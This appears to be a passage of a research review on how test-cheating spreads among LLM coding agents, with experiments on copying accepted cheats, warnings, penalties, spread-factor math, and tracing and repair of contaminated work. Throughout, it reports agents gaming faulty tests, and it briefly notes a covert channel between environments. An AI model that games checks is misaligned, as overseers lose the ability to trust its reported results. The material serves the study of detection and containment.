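An agent that has seen a cheat accepted may be more likely to cheat on later work. Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record after they had worked on a first. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat in the first record cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if the first record had been empty. The effect seems to depend mostly on the conversation, which an operator can discard.

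Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. In every network, one planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. On one of the two problems, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while the rest cheated 2% of the time.

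The planted cheater probably didn't cause most of the cheating. Only six agents in each network could see its code, about 3% of those free to choose, yet 11% cheated in the first round. In a follow-up experiment, 14% of agents cheated when they saw only six honest teammates whose code had failed, and none cheated when the record was empty. Repeated failure may have led agents to look for another way to pass.

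On the other problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. The task therefore matters a lot, and the evidence that cheating spreads through large networks comes from a single programming problem. Cheating reached more agents when Vaid linked them at random (34%) than when linked agents had neighbours in common (26%), but the experiment was too small to establish this difference.

### Warnings from honest agents

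Honest agents can reduce copying by warning their teammates early. In one experiment with an unlabelled cheat in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated when they received no warning, 12 did after one honest teammate named the faulty test and the rule in the team chat, and 2 did after two warnings. A message from the cheater recommending its approach made no difference.

The warning was much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat. In another experiment, 82% of warned agents cheated when the record labelled the cheat "accepted", compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. The warning's location mattered too. When an honest agent's note about aborting the task appeared in the record instead of the chat, 78 of 84 agents still cheated, compared with 81 of 84 without the note. Warnings also helped in the large networks, where 12% of agents were cheating three rounds later, compared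 with 30% without warnings.

*Mind Viruses* (2026), a study of ideas that spread from agent to agent, also found that the ideas did not spread to agents that had been explicitly warned. But operators can't count on agents to warn each other unprompted. In Ozer and colleagues' coding teams, agents rarely confronted a teammate that cheated.

### Why agents copy

An agent could learn from a cheat's code how to pass a test that honest code fails. If the cheat was accepted, the agent could also infer that the team allows the practice. Or it could imitate whatever is in its context, as language models often do, without inferring anything about what is allowed.

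The label experiments give the best evidence that agents infer a norm. Agents saw identical code, so knowing the method can't explain why 96% copied it when it was accepted and 68% when an audit had reversed the decision. The sentence about acceptance also led to many cheats even when agents had no example to copy. Vaid looked for the same effect inside Llama-3.1-8B, using a probe trained to detect when the model had been told that cheating was permitted. The probe scored an accepted cheat at 0.49 and an unlabelled one at 0.35, on a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (explicit permission), but the margins of error overlap.

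Learning how to cheat also matters. When agents working alone saw an anonymous snippet containing a working cheat, the number that cheated rose from 4 to 12 out of 60. This could help explain why so many agents copied rejected work.

The experiments don't isolate imitation, because every cheat shown to the agents also taught them a method. Agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases, but cheats written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84, so the form of the code seems to matter. They copied a cheat in all 84 cases when it came from a teammate, and in 72 of 84 when the record presented it as their own earlier attempt. A teammate's example therefore has a somewhat stronger effect but isn't necessary. Telling agents that teammates had cheated and been accepted, without showing them the code, would help separate the norm from the other two explanations.

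### Showing the penalty without the method

Rejecting a cheat penalizes its author, but other agents can still learn from the example. A reviewer can therefore detect almost every cheat without deterring the next one. Rejection was also a weak deterrent in Vaid's automatic system because honest code failed too. An agent that expects rejection whether or not it cheats loses nothing by cheating. Similarly, no fine deters deviance if the detector accuses honest and deviant agents equally often. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests. If those tests are correct, only honest code can pass.

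News of a penalty can deter other agents when it doesn't teach them anything new about breaking the rule. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested 12 models that chose suppliers for a company. A regulation required certified suppliers for large purchases, but they cost almost twice as much as uncertified ones. When the agents also read that fines were small and unlikely, Grok 4.1 Fast complied in 8% of trials and Gemini 3 Flash in 12%. After they learned that another company had been fined, compliance rose to 92% and 80%. Learning that another company had escaped an audit lowered compliance, reliably in two models.

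These agents already knew how to break the rule, since they only had to pick the cheaper supplier. They learned only about the consequences from the news. Vaid's audit note also reported a penalty, but the record still contained the working cheat, and 68% of agents copied it. An operator could apply both findings by announcing the penalty while hiding the cheat's code. Nobody seems to have tested this.

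### Removing the work and isolating the agent

Vaid leaves open whether removing a rejected cheat from the shared record would stop the spread. The other experiments suggest that removal would help agents that haven't yet read the cheat, but not necessarily those that have. The operator could restart those agents in new conversations, because the habit mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over. The operator should also keep a copy of the cheat outside the agents' reach, as evidence for the sanction, and repair or at least flag the faulty test. Adding a note that the test was faulty cut copying from 86% to 44% in GPT-4.1, but only from 95% to 81% in Luna.

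Isolating the first cheater does little once others have copied the cheat. Hu and colleagues passed code along chains of agents and found that cheating sometimes continued after the original cheater had left. In some chains, cheating became more common as agents added comments that made it look more legitimate.

Their analysis shows when a rare cheat will spread. Suppose each agent sees k submissions that passed the tests. Let θ be the chance that it cheats after seeing exactly one cheat among them, and u the chance that it solves the problem when it sees none. If a small share x of passing submissions are cheats, an agent sees one with a probability of about k × x, and the share in the next generation is about x multiplied by:

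spread factor = k × θ / u

Cheating grows if this factor is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. With k = 5, θ = 6% and u = 20%, the factor is 1.5. If agents could solve 60% of the problems, raising u to 60%, it would fall to 0.5 because honest solutions would displace the cheats. With u still at 20%, showing each agent two submissions instead of five would lower the factor to 0.6, if θ stayed the same. In Vaid's tasks u was zero, since no honest solution could pass, so they are close to a worst case. Cheating should spread less in teams whose tests usually work.

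Limiting whose output each agent sees keeps out useful work as well as cheats. A reviewer could filter the work instead. The reviewers that Hu and colleagues tested blocked most cheats but also rejected some genuine solutions. Most of these reviewers approved more cheats when they knew the code had passed the tests.

An operator also has to know which channels exist between agents. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) showed that two supposedly separate test environments could exchange data over a default network. Cutting off the receiver's network access closed the channel. The paper also found that models that rarely did harm on normal tasks often continued harmful work that another agent seemed to have started. The researchers supplied that work themselves, so the result doesn't show that harmful behavior would keep spreading between agents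 on its own.

### Tracing what a cheat influenced

By the time an operator finds a cheat, other agents may have summarised its work, built on it or saved it in their notes. *SoK: When Safe Agents Fail Together* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, therefore distinguishes containment from recovery. Isolating an agent or cutting a link can stop further spread, but it doesn't repair the files, memories and decisions the agent has already affected. To recover, an operator has to find everything derived from the bad work, withdraw any permissions other agents gained through it, repair what remains and check that the repair worked.

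This requires a record of what depended on what. Of the 44 evaluations Yang and colleagues examined, 20 used full logs of the agents' activity, but only one of those reported an explicit dependency graph. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to restore an earlier state. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) adds that even a careful rollback reaches only the copies and summaries the operator has found.

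Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PropGuard*, tested a system that attempts such a repair. It builds a graph with a point for each agent in each round, and links each point to others through messages and the agent's own earlier state. A trained model starts at suspicious points and follows the links to trace a path. The system then identifies which points are harmful and whether the harm entered through a message, a tool, a memory or the agent's own response. It corrects the earliest harmful points and reruns the later steps that depended on them.

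Yan and colleagues tested five attacks that planted malicious instructions or false information in a chain of agents. The attacks succeeded 38% of the time on average without a defence, 20% to 22% with three earlier graph-based methods and 10% with PropGuard. A cheat that an agent copies from a teammate may be harder to trace than these attacks, because it can look like ordinary code. Rerunning later steps takes computing time and can't recall an email or reverse a payment.

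### Measuring the whole response

*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) tested detection, blame and intervention together in 87,480 simulated runs. The agents were simple programs that learn from rewards, not language models. They either shared a limited resource, where the violation was taking too much, or played a public goods game, where it was contributing too little.

The Adaptive Accountability Framework logs every action and monitors measures such as inequality for a lasting change. At each step it subtracts the normal level and a margin from the current reading, then adds the result to a running total that cannot fall below zero. If the normal level is 10, the margin 2 and the alarm threshold 15, three readings of 17 in a row each add 5, which takes the total from 0 to 15 and triggers an alarm. The framework then uses the log to estimate which agents contributed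 most to the problem. It first lowers those agents' rewards, and can then restrict their communication or install a patch that blocks forbidden actions.

The framework reduced violations by a median of 11.9% compared with ordinary learning agents across 324 combinations of settings, while total welfare rose by 0.4%. In runs of 2,000 steps, it took a median of 71 steps to detect attackers. When 10% of agents were attackers, the agent it ranked as most responsible was an attacker 97% of the time. That rate is good for choosing one agent to act against, but it doesn't mean the framework found every attacker.

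Alqithami also tested the parts separately. The table shows the violation rate for 50 agents that shared a resource, with no attackers.

| Version | Violation rate |
|---|---|
| No framework | 75.4% |
| Detection only | 75.4% |
| Penalties only | 75.4% |
| Patches only | 62.7% |
| Full framework without the step that assigns blame | 75.4% |
| Full framework | 62.6% |

The patches produced all of the improvement, and detection and penalties didn't help on their own. Alqithami proves that local penalties limit violations if they exceed the attacker's gain, and concludes that local penalties are sufficient, but the experiment doesn't support that conclusion for the penalties it used. Assigning blame mattered, probably because it identifies which agents to patch.

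The framework also made the division of the resource slightly less equal in this setting. Its benefit shrank in larger groups. With 500 agents, it reduced violations by only 1.5% without attackers and 4.1% when 5% of the agents were attackers. Running time and communication grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents.

A fixed rule that blocked every excessive request eliminated violations by design and gave the 50 agents a welfare score of 2.60, compared with 2.48 under the full framework and 2.45 without it. An operator that can define a violation precisely enough to patch an offender can often block that violation for every agent from the start. Tracing and repair are more useful for conduct that the operator recognises as a violation only after seeing its effects.
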